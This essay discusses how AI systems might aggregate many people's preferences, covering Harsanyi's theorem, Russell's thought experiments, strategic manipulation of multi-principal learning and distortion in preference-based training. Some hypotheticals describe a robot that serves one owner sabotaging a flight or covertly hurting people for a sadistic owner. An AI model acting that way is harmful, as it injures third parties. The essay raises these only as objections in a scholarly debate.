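Extra loyalty to Harriet would have to be enormous to keep Robbie at home by itself. If his evening is worth 1 to her and 1,000 to a starving family, he stays only if her preferences count more than a thousand times as much as theirs. A Robbie with that weighting would also delay a plane carrying 300 strangers to gain 1 for her, even if each stranger lost 3. Most people think Harriet may keep her robot at home but may not use it to sabotage a flight. A weighted sum cannot express that difference, because it treats harming someone and failing to help them alike whenever the numbers are equal. Compensating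 Harriet is more promising, since it changes what she wants instead of how much her preferences count, but somebody has to pay for it.

### Harsanyi's theorem

The main mathematical argument for adding up preferences is a theorem that Harsanyi published in 1955. It has three premises:

1. Each person's preferences among lotteries meet von Neumann and Morgenstern's conditions, so a utility function represents them.
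2. The preferences on which the machine acts for the whole group meet the same conditions.
3. If every person is indifferent between two lotteries, so is the machine.

It follows that the machine must maximize a weighted sum of the individual utilities:

U = w₁u₁ + w₂u₂ + … + wₙuₙ

For example, suppose Robbie can choose among an outcome worth 10 to Alice and 0 to Bob, an outcome worth 0 to Alice and 10 to Bob, and a compromise worth 5 to each. A coin toss between the first two outcomes has an expected utility of 5 for each person, so both are indifferent between the toss and the compromise. Robbie must then be indifferent too, by the third premise. The second premise makes the toss worth the average of the first two outcomes to him, so the compromise must also be worth that average, and he can't value it more for being equal. The same reasoning applies to every other mixture of outcomes,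 and only a weighted sum of people's utilities meets all the resulting constraints.

The theorem fixes the form of the machine's objective but not the weights. A machine that gives Harriet a weight of 1 and everyone else 0 meets all three premises, so the theorem rules out neither the Robbie who delays the plane nor the Robbie who leaves for Somalia. If the machine must also prefer any change that benefits someone and harms nobody, every weight has to be positive, but some may be tiny. Harsanyi needed a separate argument for equal weights. He asked what someone would choose for a society if they were equally likely to be any of its members. Such a person would maximize average utility. Russell adopts equal weights for an impersonal machine.

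Sen objected that the theorem does not establish utilitarianism in the usual sense, because the numbers being added come from choices between gambles and need not measure how well anyone's life goes. Suppose we could measure well-being directly, and Alice and Bob are both cautious, so each one's utility is the square root of their well-being. One policy gives each of them a well-being of 25, and another gives Alice 64 and Bob nothing. The equal policy has the higher sum of utilities, 10 compared with 8, even though the unequal policy has the higher total well-being, 64 compared with 50. On Sen's view, Harsanyi showed how to write down a group ranking that meets his conditions, but left open whether the sum has any moral significance.

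This is less of a problem for Russell than for a classical utilitarian, since Russell wants machines to serve preferences rather than well-being. But it makes the weights harder to justify, because we can't tell from how Alice feels about gambles whether a unit of her utility matters as much as a unit of Bob's.

The economist Peter Diamond objected to the second premise. Suppose Robbie has one concert ticket, and giving it to Alice is as good as giving it to Bob because they want it equally. The premise implies that tossing a coin for the ticket can't be better than simply giving it to either of them, yet many people think the toss is fairer. Russell can reply that if Bob cares about having had a chance, his utility already includes that. This reply makes fairness matter only to the extent that people want it, as with Harriet's right to climb Everest.

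### When people disagree about the facts

Russell points out that Harsanyi also assumed, without stating it, that everyone has the same beliefs about how the world will turn out. Russell's example is two children in Robbie's care. Alice expects rain and wants to go to the movies, while Bob expects sun and wants to go to the beach. Robbie can please both by announcing that they will go to the movies if it rains and to the beach if it doesn't.

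Suppose each child is 90 percent sure, and each values the outing they want at 1 and the other at 0, whatever the weather. If Robbie tosses a coin, each has an expected utility of 0.5. Under his conditional plan, Alice expects 0.9 because she is confident of rain, and Bob expects 0.9 because he is confident of sun. To find this plan, Robbie adds Alice's expected utility, calculated with her beliefs, to Bob's, calculated with his. For the case of rain, the sum contains

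0.9 × u(Alice) + 0.1 × u(Bob)

so rain shifts the weights nine to one toward Alice, and sun shifts them nine to one toward Bob.

In *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning*, Critch (2017) proved in general that if no other plan would be better for one person without being worse for another, each judging by their own beliefs, then the weights a machine gives to people's preferences must shift over time toward those whose beliefs better predict what it observes. *Servant of Many Masters* (2017) presents the result as an extension of Harsanyi's formula to people who start with different beliefs, and Desai, Critch and Russell developed it further in 2018.

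The plan is efficient because it is a bet that both children are glad to accept, but it looks unfair once the weather is known. The shifts also accumulate. After three rainy days on which each child was 90 percent sure, the ratio is 9³, or 729 to 1, and Bob has almost no say in anything Robbie does, including decisions unrelated to the weather. Few people choose their beliefs, and someone misled by poor schooling or a censored press would lose influence for it.

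The gain is also partly an illusion. Exactly one child gets the outing they want, so the total is 1 whatever Robbie does. Both children expect to do better than under a coin toss only because at least one of them has the wrong odds. On Harsanyi's own account of informed preferences, Robbie should presumably tell the children instead if he has a reliable forecast, just as a doctor should tell Ron that his medicine won't work. The children would then have nothing left to bet on, because they would agree about the weather.

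The result may still matter in Critch's setting, where the players are deciding whether to build a machine together and each judges the plan by their own beliefs before agreeing to it. Two governments that distrust each other's forecasts might accept a machine with shifting weights and reject one with fixed weights. The case for shifting weights is that they can help people agree to build the machine, so it is much weaker for a machine that already serves everyone.

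### Comparing one person's utility with another's

Even if everyone shares the same beliefs, giving their utilities equal weight is meaningful only if those utilities are on a common scale. Suppose a pinprick is worth −1 to Alice and a lollipop +1, while for Bob they are worth −1,000 and +1,000. Multiplying all of a person's utilities by 1,000 never changes what that person chooses, so no choice that Alice or Bob makes alone can reveal the difference. But a machine that adds up their utilities will always give the lollipop to Bob, and will prick Alice 999 times to spare Bob one pinprick.

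The economists William Stanley Jevons and Kenneth Arrow doubted that anyone could meaningfully compare different people's utilities. The philosopher Robert Nozick argued in 1974 that adding them up would be a bad idea even if the comparison made sense. He imagined a "utility monster", someone who gets far more utility from everything than other people do. If a loaf of bread is worth 1,000 to the monster and at most 100 to anyone else, and the monster never gets full, a machine that maximizes the sum will give it every loaf and let everyone else starve.

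Russell considers replying that no human utility monsters exist, but finds this inadequate. All humans are utility monsters compared with rats or bacteria, and public policy already treats them that way. If utility scales can differ between species, they might also differ between people. Another option is to treat everyone as having the same scale even if they don't. This keeps a utility monster from dominating the total, but it means giving up the claim to maximize the true sum of utilities.

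Russell is more hopeful about measuring people's preference scales. If Alice and Bob both smile at a lollipop and their brains respond in similar ways, it would be odd to insist that one enjoys it a thousand times more. One could also compare lollipops and pinpricks with something everyone has in roughly equal amounts, such as time. If Alice would wait five extra minutes in an airport for a lollipop and Bob would wait ten, that is some evidence about how much each wants it. He suspects that people's scales differ, but usually not by very large factors, and that a machine could start with a broad prior over them and learn more by observation.

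This seems reasonable for lollipops and pain, because people have similar bodies. It is harder to apply to a religious conviction or the wish to be left alone, which have no obvious common physical sign. Time is also an imperfect measure, because five minutes may mean more to a surgeon between operations than to someone on holiday. A machine can't learn the scales from choices alone, however many it observes, so its conclusions will depend on what its designers assume about smiles, brains and time. People who know that the machine is measuring them would have a reason to act like utility monsters.

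### Consequences, rules and rights

One response to the utility monster is to give people rights that no gain in total utility can override. Russell prefers consequentialism, the view that one should judge choices by their expected results. He argues that people build machines to bring about results, and that it makes little sense to build one that follows a moral rule when the results would be highly undesirable for humanity. He sees rules as useful only as shortcuts, like the precalculated almanac that Mill's sailors take to sea.

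Russell also thinks it is incoherent to object that consequentialism would have terrible consequences. A machine that judges by consequences should have counted them and chosen differently, so any such failure shows only that someone applied the theory wrongly.

This reply answers critics who think the machine has overlooked something, but not critics who think that adding is the wrong way to combine what happens to different people. Suppose a secret experiment harms one person by 1,000 units and benefits two million others by 0.001 units each. The machine would include the harm in its calculation and still go ahead, because the benefits total 2,000. The philosopher John Rawls objected that utilitarianism treats a society as if it were one big person, who can sensibly accept pain in one part of life for a larger gain in another. In the experiment, nobody gets both the pain and the gain. Nozick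 concluded that rights should limit what anyone may do in pursuit of a goal, instead of being one more item to weigh.

Russell can answer that people would hate to live in a world that permitted such experiments. Preferences in his sense cover whole futures, so their dislike counts even if they never find out about an experiment. That would block the experiment in many cases. But he says that unhappiness about a broken rule does not have infinite weight, so a large enough total benefit could still outweigh it.

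Errors in a machine's estimates give a consequentialist another reason to want firm rights. In this example, if the benefit to each of the others were 0.0004 instead of 0.001, the harm would exceed the total benefit, and no method of comparing people is accurate to the fourth decimal place. A rule against seriously harming anyone for the sake of many tiny benefits would prevent the worst of these errors. This argument is strongest for the powerful machines that Russell has in mind, because their errors would affect the most people.

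### Assistance games with several people

People may lie to such machines, which is a more immediate problem for researchers who want to build them. *Multi-Principal Assistance Games* (Fickinger, Zhuang and colleagues, 2020), which Russell co-authored, extends the assistance game to a robot that serves several people at once. The robot tries to maximize a combination of everyone's payoffs, such as the sum, while each person tries to maximize their own. Harriet gains by teaching Robbie what she wants when he serves only her, but she may gain by misleading him when he serves other people too.

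Suppose Robbie watches Alice and Bob each set the temperature of a shared office for a day, then sets it permanently to the average. Alice likes 18°C and Bob likes 22°C, so Robbie chooses 20°C if both are honest, but if Bob sets it to 26°C on his day, the average becomes his preferred 22°C. Fickinger and colleagues showed that people can manipulate a standard form of inverse reinforcement learning in the same way when it pools several people's demonstrations. It looks for a reward that would reproduce the average demonstration, so a dishonest person exaggerates just enough to move that average to their own ideal. In a follow-up, Fickinger, Critch and colleagues (2020) proved that a computer can find the best such demonstration efficiently, so we can't rely on manipulation being too difficult.

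Changing the formula doesn't remove the problem. The philosopher Allan Gibbard proved in the 1970s that if there are more than two possible outcomes and people may have any preferences, every deterministic rule either makes one person a dictator or sometimes rewards strategic behavior. Rules that use chance can avoid rewarding strategic behavior only if they are lotteries over rules that each either let one person choose or consider only two outcomes.

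Gibbard's theorem applies when people merely state what they want. Fickinger and colleagues proposed having people demonstrate their preferences through actions that affect their own reward. Bob has to sit in a 26°C office for a day to mislead Robbie, and if he must do so for a month, lying may not be worth it. They call an arrangement "collegial" if people earn enough of their reward through their own actions. Suppose rewards are whole numbers no larger than M, and each person gives their own actions more than M times as much weight as the robot's. Then nobody gains by lying, whatever rule the robot uses. For a single choice, this is because a lie lowers the reward from a person's own action by at least one point, while the robot's response can add at most M points, which together carry less weight than that one point.

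Even a smaller personal stake reduces the incentive to vote strategically. With three voters, three options and a simple vote, a third of all possible preferences give a voter some reason to be strategic. If each voter also has to experience the chosen option once, only a ninth do. In 2016, pranksters taught Tay, a Microsoft chatbot, to make racist remarks within a day of its release. Fickinger and colleagues argue that this would not have happened if Tay had learned from people's work accounts, where such remarks would have had consequences for them.

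This condition is hard to meet, though. In a simulated grid world, one dishonest person began to behave honestly only when their demonstration mattered more than 100 times as much to them as what the robot did later. If a household robot watches people for a week and then works for ten years, its later work would matter more to them than their demonstrations.

Even when people are honest, Robbie may not learn enough about their preferences. Suppose three options are worth 0.6, 0.4 and 0 to Alice, and 0, 0.4 and 0.6 to Bob. The middle option has the highest total, 0.8, but neither of them will choose it on their own, so Robbie will never see anyone want it. Fickinger and colleagues therefore designed a method in which the robot hands control to each person in turn and carries out an action only if that person hasn't chosen it before. Impatient people choose their favorite action first, then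 their second favorite, and so on, which reveals their whole ranking. An action gets 1 point from a person who chooses it first, 1/2 from one who chooses it second and 1/3 from one who chooses it third. The robot then picks an action at random half the time, and otherwise picks one with a probability proportional to its points.

In this example the middle option gets 1 point and the others 4/3 each, so the robot picks the middle option, which is the best one, only about 30 percent of the time. The robot has only each person's ranking, which puts that option second but doesn't show how close it is to first. Fickinger and colleagues proved that, even in the worst case, the best possible total is at most a constant times √(M log M) times the total the robot achieves on average, where M is now the number of actions. The bound assumes that each person's utilities add up to 1, a version of Russell's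 suggestion to treat all scales as equal. That assumption favors single-minded people, since someone who cares about only one option can put the whole 1 on it.

### What training on pooled ratings adds up

Companies already combine many people's preferences when they train language models on human ratings. In 2024, Vincent Conitzer, Russell and others argued that companies should do this with guidance from social choice theory, the study of how groups can make decisions from individual preferences. Developers have to decide who gives feedback, what form it takes and how to combine it when people disagree. The usual method, which nobody chose for its merits, combines preferences by treating disagreement as noise around a single correct answer.

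Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026) explain in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* that, with unlimited data and a separate score for every answer, the learned scores rank answers exactly as the Borda count does, a voting rule from the eighteenth century. An answer's Borda score is the chance that a randomly chosen rater prefers it to a randomly chosen alternative. This rule favors answers that most people find acceptable over answers that some love and others hate.

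Choosing the answer with the highest average win rate is also sensitive to near-copies. Suppose 60 percent of raters prefer answer A to answer B, so A wins. Now add a slightly clumsier version of B that everyone ranks just below the original. A still beats each alternative 60 percent of the time. B beats A 40 percent of the time and its own copy every time, so its average is 70 percent and it wins, even though no rater has changed their mind about A and B. This can easily happen in practice because language models produce many versions of the same answer. One proposed remedy gives less weight to answers that have many close neighbors, but someone still has to decide what counts as close.

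Real reward models have a further weakness, because they calculate scores from features that answers share instead of scoring each answer separately. Halpern and colleagues describe a proof that such a model can rank one answer below another even when every rater prefers the first. The model has to fit all the comparisons with one set of parameters, so it may get a unanimous one wrong to fit the others better.

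### How much utility the comparisons lose

These are faults in one rule, but some losses would occur under any rule. *Distortion of AI Alignment* (Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang, 2025) measures these losses by distortion, the worst-case ratio of the highest average utility any model could have given people to the average utility the trained model gives them. The paper assumes that each person's utilities lie between 0 and 1 and that people choose between two answers by the noisy-choice formula, with β measuring reliability.

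Suppose β = 5 and a fifth of people value answer A at 1 and every other answer at 0. Everyone else values A at 0 and each other answer at 0.1. When raters compare A with another answer, the minority choose A about 99 percent of the time. The majority choose A about 38 percent of the time, because their preference for the other answer is weak. Overall, A wins almost exactly half its comparisons, as does every other answer. But A has an average utility of 0.2, and each of the others has 0.08. If there are many answers and each rater makes one comparison, no method can identify A, however many raters there are, so any method will probably choose an answer that is only 40 percent as good.

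Gölz and colleagues proved that because of cases like this, no method can guarantee a distortion below

(β / 2) × (1 + e^−β) / (1 − e^−β)

They also proved that the usual training method never exceeds the square of this number if it can choose any answer. For large β, its worst case is at least about β, roughly twice the minimum. An alternative called Nash learning from human feedback attains the minimum exactly. It looks for a mixture of answers that no other mixture would beat in more than half of all comparisons, rather than giving each answer a score.

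| β | Minimum for any method, attained by Nash learning | Upper limit for the usual method |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.08 | 1.17 |
| 5 | 2.5 | 6.4 |
| 10 | 5.0 | 25 |

The loss grows as raters become more reliable because the frequency of their mistakes indicates how strong their preferences are. Someone who barely prefers an answer will often choose the other one by mistake, while someone who cares a great deal rarely will. If raters never make mistakes, their choices show only which answer they prefer.

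Developers also keep a trained model close to its original version. Gölz and colleagues found that the usual method can then do exponentially worse as β grows. In their example, most comparisons involve an answer that the original model almost never gives. The learned scores fit those comparisons well but misorder the other two answers, which are the ones the model has to choose between. In 2026, Oko, Ulichney and colleagues showed in *Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited* that this happens because the rated answers come from a different distribution than the model's own. When the two distributions match and developers cap the learned scores, the usual method is within a constant factor of the best possible. The practical advice is therefore to collect ratings on answers like those the model gives, although some loss remains that no method can avoid.

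Asking each person more than one question would reduce that loss. With only one comparison per person, a population indifferent between two answers looks the same as one split evenly between strong supporters of each. Halpern and colleagues report that, under some assumptions about how preferences vary, two comparisons per person are enough to identify the kinds of people in a population and how common each kind is. Developers could then pursue goals other than the sum.

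### Who loses when the average is good

A method can do well on average and still serve one group badly. In *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*, Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026) designed a method that gives different answers to different kinds of users and achieves the minimum distortion for every group in a chosen list, even if the groups overlap. They tested it on 3,369 people's ratings of four coffees, using one simulated comparison per person. The groups included coffee experts and people who worked from home. For the worst-off group, distortion was 1.08 under the new method and 1.28 under Nash learning, which learns from the whole population's preferences. Mixing the four coffees equally, without learning any preferences, gave that group a distortion of 1.12, which was better than Nash learning.

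This method avoids the conflict by letting people have different things, which is possible with coffee and with most questions to a chatbot. It would not help with the temperature of a shared office or the large decisions Russell worries about, where everyone has to live with the same result.

*Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues, 2026) studies shared decisions of this kind, assuming that each person's utility is a weighted sum of an option's features. Under this assumption, a model that is trained on pooled ratings and chooses between two answers with the probabilities it has learned gives people the same average utility as picking a random rater for each question and doing what that rater would choose. (The Borda result instead concerns how the learned scores rank the answers.) If raters never make mistakes and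 the same mix of people rates every question, this rule is a lottery over dictators, one of the few rules that Gibbard's theorem allows. Nobody gains by lying about their preferences, but the rule ignores how much people care, and in the worst case it achieves only a negligible fraction of the best possible total utility.

The worst case did not occur in their data, which covered kidney allocation, food donations, trolley problems and chatbot answers. But when they modeled the preferences of 2,387 people who had compared chatbot answers, some people were worse off than if the model had chosen at random. This happened both with pooled ratings and with the model that maximized total utility.

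Wojtowicz and colleagues therefore propose maximizing total utility while keeping everyone at or above a chosen floor. This is equivalent to maximizing a weighted sum that gives extra weight to the people who would otherwise fall below the floor. In the chatbot data, higher floors lowered average utility, mostly because protecting a small number of people required large reductions in other people's utility.

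A floor gives each person something like a right, and it would stop Robbie from ruining one person's life for the sake of many small benefits to others. It departs from Harsanyi's theorem because the extra weights depend on which options are available, while Harsanyi's weights stay the same across decisions. The floor also means the same thing for everyone only if there is a common scale. Whoever sets the floors and weights has considerable power over other people, but developers who train on pooled ratings already exercise that power when they choose which raters to hire.

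## Preferences for harm to others

A machine that adds up everyone's preferences also adds up the hostile ones. One worry is that the machine might pick up the vices of the people it observes. Another is that even if it picks up none of them and remains entirely benevolent, it might help people hurt one another because it is trying to satisfy their preferences.

### Learning from people who behave badly

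Some worry that a machine that learns from people will copy their bad behavior. Russell responds with the example of an official who takes bribes to educate his children. A machine can learn the man's motive without adopting his methods. Russell compares the machine to a criminologist, who can study criminals without becoming one.

This works only if the machine identifies the motive correctly. In another of Russell's examples, an angry and frustrated Harriet slaps ten-year-old Alice and may regret it at once. Robbie should usually attribute the slap to anger and poor self-control rather than infer that Harriet enjoys hurting children. If he got this wrong, he would either serve a preference she doesn't have or discount what she really wants.

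Russell's answer also assumes a machine that infers what people want and then helps them get it. It offers no protection when engineers train a system to imitate people, because the system can reproduce human vices directly. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Making AIs less likely to be spiteful* considers machines that are themselves spiteful, meaning that they want to frustrate others' preferences as an end in itself. It suggests that making spite less likely could be worthwhile even if developers fail to align a machine with their intentions. Russell's first principle rules out a spiteful machine because it leaves the machine no wishes of its own, but it still allows a machine to serve spiteful people.

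### The caring-factor model

If Robbie were loyal only to a sadistic Harriet, he would look for legal or untraceable ways to hurt people. He would then tell her what he had done, since she can't enjoy harm she doesn't know about. Robbie is safer if he serves everyone, because the victims' preferences count too. Russell's model of how people care about each other can be used to calculate how much safer he would be.

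The model divides a person's utility into two parts. Intrinsic well-being, w, is how well the person's own life goes, including shelter, warmth and safety. The rest comes from the well-being of others. The caring factor C_AB is the amount by which Alice's utility changes when Bob's intrinsic well-being rises by one unit. For two people:

U_A = w_A + C_AB × w_B

U_B = w_B + C_BA × w_A

If C_AB is positive, Alice is nice to Bob, and if it is zero, she is selfish. If it is negative, she gains from his loss even when her own life does not otherwise improve, which Russell calls negative altruism. This differs from ordinary greed, in which Alice takes Bob's share because she wants it and doesn't care whether he suffers.

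Adding the two equations gives

U_A + U_B = (1 + C_BA) × w_A + (1 + C_AB) × w_B

With more people, each person's well-being also has a weight of 1 plus the sum of the caring factors that others direct at that person. Russell does not work out these weights in the book, but they follow from his equations.

Suppose Alice's factor toward Bob is −0.5 and he is indifferent to her. Bob's well-being then counts half as much as hers. A machine that could give 10 units of well-being to Bob or 6 to Alice would choose Alice, because Bob's gain of 10 would make her 5 worse off, for a net gain of 5.

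Suppose Alice values Bob's well-being by a factor of −1.5, so she gains 1.5 units of utility for each unit he loses. His well-being then has a weight of 1 − 1.5 = −0.5 in their combined utility. Taking 10 units from him lowers his utility by 10 and raises hers by 15. Their combined utility rises by 5, so a machine that maximizes it will hurt him. This happens whenever her factor is below −1.

Few people hate anyone that much, but mild dislike adds up. If twenty villagers each have a factor of −0.06 toward one outsider, their factors add up to −1.2, so the outsider's weight is −0.2. Taking 10 units from the outsider pleases each villager by 0.6, or 12 altogether, so the total rises by 2. Seventeen such villagers would be enough to make the outsider's weight negative. In a city of a million people, each would need a factor only slightly below minus one millionth.

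Philosophers had raised the same objection to utilitarianism. Bernard Williams imagined a small minority whose mere presence a prejudiced majority finds very disagreeable, and observed that a utilitarian calculation might favor removing them. R. M. Hare replied that such cases are unrealistic, since no actual Nazis wanted to be rid of Jews so intensely that satisfying that desire would outweigh the victims' suffering. Chang (2000), in *A Liberal Theory of Social Welfare*, answers that even a weak desire would outweigh the suffering if the persecutors outnumbered the victims by enough. Chang adds that milder cases are realistic, because counting racist or xenophobic preferences could easily tip a close decision about segregation or immigration.

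### People whom others love

The same formula gives extra weight to popular people. If the twenty villagers each had a factor of +0.06 toward someone, that person would count as 2.2 people. A child with two parents and four grandparents who each care at 0.5 would have a weight of 4, while an orphan whom nobody knows would have a weight of 1. If there were only one dose of medicine and either child would benefit equally from it, the machine would give it to the child with the family. One defense is that more people would grieve for that child, but the orphan would still be denied the medicine for having no relatives.

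Russell considers a related case in which Alice is selfish and Bob cares about her. If Bob's factor is 0.5, Alice's weight is 1.5 and Bob's is 1. If Robbie has 100 units of resources to divide, and each doubling of a person's share adds the same amount to that person's well-being, he will give Alice 60 and Bob 40. Russell asks whether it is unfair for Bob to get less because he is nicer. He replies that Bob would be at peace with the result and would even resist a transfer from Alice to himself, because it would make him less happy overall. For readers who find this unrealistic, Russell suggests thinking of Alice as Bob's newborn daughter.

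The equations do not support this reply. At the division that maximizes the total, moving a tiny amount from Alice to Bob leaves the total practically unchanged. Alice is selfish, so she loses from the transfer, and Bob must therefore gain. If Bob could decide, he would keep about 67 units and give her 33. Robbie counts Alice's well-being once for her sake and again for Bob's, so he gives her more than Bob wants her to have.

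### Harsanyi's exclusion

Harsanyi proposed ignoring preferences that come from "sadism, envy, resentment, and malice" when adding up utilities. He argued that we try to satisfy other people's preferences out of sympathy for them, and sympathy for one person can't oblige us to help that person hurt another. Russell cautiously agrees that designers may reasonably interfere here.

In the model, this means replacing every negative factor with zero, so that nobody's weight falls below 1. Chang points out that merely reducing the weight of hostile preferences would not be enough. If the machine counted them at a tenth of their strength, it would take 167 villagers instead of 17 to make the outsider's weight negative.

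Some hostility would disappear without a special rule, because a machine that serves informed preferences already corrects mistakes. Harsanyi gives the example of someone who resented a bad teacher and, many years later, dislikes a stranger with the same accent. The villagers may likewise wrongly believe that the outsider is a thief. The exclusion is needed for people who know the facts and still want to do harm. Such people seem to exist. Edge's *Antisocial Preferences* describes economic experiments, such as money-burning games, in which people are willing to make others worse off even at a cost to themselves.

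Harsanyi's exclusion can also conflict with what everyone wants. Suppose Alice and Bob are enemies and each has a factor of −1.5 toward the other. If both lose 10 units of well-being, each also gains 15 from the other's loss, so both prefer to be ruined together. A machine that counts all their preferences will ruin them, while one that excludes malice will protect them both against their will. Economists generally accept the Pareto principle, under which an outcome everyone prefers is better. Chang argues that a theory can satisfy this principle and still exclude hostile preferences, provided it does so only on behalf of someone who wants the protection, as the outsider would but the two enemies would not. Harsanyi's reason supports excluding the enemies' hostile preferences too, since sympathy for Alice doesn't require anyone to hurt Bob just because he would like to hurt her too.

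### Envy and pride

Russell thinks negative altruism comes less often from sadism than from envy and pride. Envy makes Alice unhappy when Bob is better off than she is, and pride makes her happy when she is better off than he is. If E and P measure how strongly she feels each, her utility is

U_A = w_A + C_AB × w_B − E × (w_B − w_A) + P × (w_A − w_B)

= (1 + E + P) × w_A + (C_AB − E − P) × w_B

Russell subtracts envy and pride from a person's caring factor, the weight she gives to someone else's well-being, just as he would subtract malice. The economist Jeffrey Sachs told him about a farmer in Bangladesh who had lost his house, his fields, his animals and one of his children in a flood. When Sachs said the farmer must be terribly sad, the farmer replied that he was pretty happy, because his neighbor had lost his wife and all his children.

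Envy and pride also explain much of the demand for what the economist Fred Hirsch called positional goods. People value these goods partly because they are scarce or better than what others have, and one person can rise in rank only if someone else falls. Examples include an Olympic medal, a prestigious education and the right accent.

In the equations, envy and malice differ in a way that Russell doesn't mention. Envy and pride raise the weight of Alice's own well-being by as much as they lower the weight of Bob's. If Bob feels the same way about her to the same degree, the effects cancel out when the machine adds up their utilities. Mutual malice doesn't cancel out, as in the example of the two enemies.

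A machine that serves both Alice and Bob could therefore count their rivalry without favoring either, and it might leave both better off. Suppose the extra work needed to buy a bigger car lowers the buyer's well-being by 3 units, and the added comfort raises it by 1. If only one of them buys the car, that person gains 4 from the difference in status and the other loses 4. Each does better to buy the car whatever the other does, but if both buy one, each ends up 2 units worse off than if neither did. A machine acting for both would suggest that neither buy it, while a machine acting only for Alice would order one for her.

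The effects cancel only when the feelings are mutual. A modest person whose twenty neighbors each have an envy of 0.06 would have a weight of −0.2, the same as the outsider. That person could raise it to 1 only by becoming as proud as the neighbors are envious.

Russell considers giving little or no weight to envy and pride, but he has doubts. Because they are so common, ignoring them might have large effects that nobody has thought through. They may also support self-esteem, especially in their positive forms, self-respect and admiration for others.

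His other doubt is that a machine may not be able to tell envy from weak caring. If Alice's caring factor is 0.5 and her envy and pride add up to 0.25, her utility is 1.25 × w_A + 0.25 × w_B. She will give up one unit of her well-being only if Bob gains at least five. An Alice with a caring factor of 0.2 and no envy or pride would make the same choices. A machine that removed envy and pride would give Bob's well-being a weight of 1.5 in the first case and 1.2 in the second. It could not learn which weight was right by watching Alice trade her well-being against Bob's.

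### Punishment, rivalry and private lives

Harsanyi's list consists of motives, and people disagree about which motives are malicious. A murder victim's family may want the murderer to suffer. Russell treats revenge as a form of malice and thinks a policy based on deterrence and prevention would keep people in line just as well. A machine that ignored the wish for revenge would still send murderers to prison when doing so prevented more harm than it caused, but it would oppose any part of a sentence that only made them suffer. Someone who believes murderers deserve to suffer will say that the family wants justice, so a designer who excludes the family's wish takes a side in an old philosophical dispute.

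Competition raises a different problem, because a tennis player who wants to win wants her opponent to lose. Winning isn't part of intrinsic well-being as Russell defines it, since it depends on how someone else does. A machine that discarded every such preference would have trouble understanding why anyone plays tennis. The player's wish seems harmless because her opponent has agreed to the match and hopes to beat her, but the model contains only the sizes of the caring factors and can't represent that agreement.

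Some people also want to control what strangers do in private. They may want the law to forbid homosexuality or contraception, and sincerely believe that this would be good for everyone. They bear no malice toward anyone, so Harsanyi's exclusion doesn't clearly apply to them. Yet if there are enough of them, their preferences can outweigh those of the people whose lives they want to restrict.

### Ignoring every preference about other people

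The philosopher Ronald Dworkin proposed a broader exclusion that would cover these moral objections. He distinguished personal preferences, which concern one's own enjoyment of goods and opportunities, from external preferences, which concern what other people get. If a white applicant favors a law school that excludes black students, his preference is personal if he wants to improve his own chances and external if he despises black students. Dworkin thought utilitarians should count only personal preferences.

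Dworkin argued that counting external preferences is a form of double counting, because what a person gets then depends on how much others like that person as well as on what people want for themselves. The caring-factor model makes this phrase exact by counting Alice's well-being once for her and again for everyone who cares about her. H. L. A. Hart objected that ignoring external preferences would be undercounting, and would deny equal respect to the people who hold them. Chang agrees that the charge assumes what Dworkin needs to prove.

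Dworkin had another argument, about a Nazi who wants Jews to have fewer of their preferences satisfied because they are Jews. Utilitarianism holds that everyone's preferences count equally, so a utilitarian can't be neutral toward a theory that denies this. Chang replies that a utilitarian could consistently reject the Nazi's theory and still count his wish like any other taste. But such a utilitarian would be partly just counting opinions, and would sacrifice some people's interests to opinions that he or she considers baseless. Chang also finds that Dworkin's argument covers the wrong cases. It would exclude preferences based on any political theory except utilitarianism, including egalitarian ones, but not the preferences of someone who simply feels more sympathy for people of the same race. Chang still adopts Dworkin's distinction, for somewhat different reasons.

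Unequal sympathy is a good reason to adopt it, because favoritism can do much of the damage that hostility does. Suppose the twenty villagers dislike the outsider as before but also care about each other, with a factor of +0.06 for each of the other nineteen. The outsider feels nothing either way. The weights then depend on what the machine ignores:

| What the machine ignores | Outsider's weight | Each villager's weight |
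|---|---|---|
| Nothing | −0.2 | 2.14 |
| Hostile preferences | 1 | 2.14 |
| All preferences about others | 1 | 1 |

If the machine ignores only hostile preferences, it will still take 10 units from the outsider to give a villager 5, because the villager's gain counts as 5 × 2.14 = 10.7, which is more than the outsider's loss. Harsanyi's exclusion allows this because he regarded concern for family and friends as genuine and included it in the sum.

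Ignoring every preference about others also causes problems. A mother loses little if the machine ignores her wish for her child to be happy, because the machine still counts the child's happiness. But in Russell's account, animals matter only because people care about them, so a complete exclusion would leave them with no weight. It would also weaken Russell's defense against secret experiments on a few people for the benefit of many, because much of the public's dislike of such experiments is concern for the victims.

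The economist Yew-Kwang Ng also argues for ignoring altruism and malice when evaluating outcomes for society, but only to the extent that they go beyond a person's own welfare. If the villagers enjoy the outsider's misfortune, their enjoyment is part of their welfare and still counts toward the total, so the outsider would be no safer than before.

### Who decides which preferences count

Russell says that AI researchers should not decide what human preferences ought to be, yet excluding preferences for harm to others requires somebody to decide which preferences count. The two positions conflict less than they appear to, because Harsanyi's principle of preference autonomy concerns what is good for a particular person. A machine can accept that Bob's suffering would be good for Harriet, by her own standards, and still refuse to bring it about. But the first principle requires that the machine's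 only objective be to realize human preferences, and this machine would realize only those that pass a test somebody has to write.

The philosopher Robert Goodin (1995), in *Laundering preferences*, tries to base the test on people's own preferences. If an envious woman wishes she weren't envious, a machine that ignores her envy is doing what she wants. People might also agree to give up their wishes to interfere with others if everyone else does the same. Goodin argues that a sadist enjoys kicking a man more than kicking a dog only because society recognizes the man's greater dignity, so even the sadist needs public policy to uphold that dignity.

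Each argument has a gap. Some envious people are content to be envious. A large majority has little reason to agree to mutual restraint, because it has little to fear from a small minority. A sadist needs society to respect people in general, but society can do that and still make an exception for his victim.

People could instead vote on which preferences to correct. Segal and Zhou (2026), in *Aggregating Wrong Preferences*, study two ways of combining their opinions. Suppose humiliating Alice would give Bob 10 units of utility, cost her 6 and leave Carol unaffected. Alice and Carol think Bob's pleasure should count for nothing, while Bob thinks it should count in full. In the first method, each person adds up everyone's utilities, weighted by how much he or she thinks each should count. This gives −6 for Alice, −6 for Carol and +4 for Bob, for a total of −8. In the second, society first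 adds up the three opinions about each person's utility, which gives 10 for Bob and −18 for Alice, also a total of −8.

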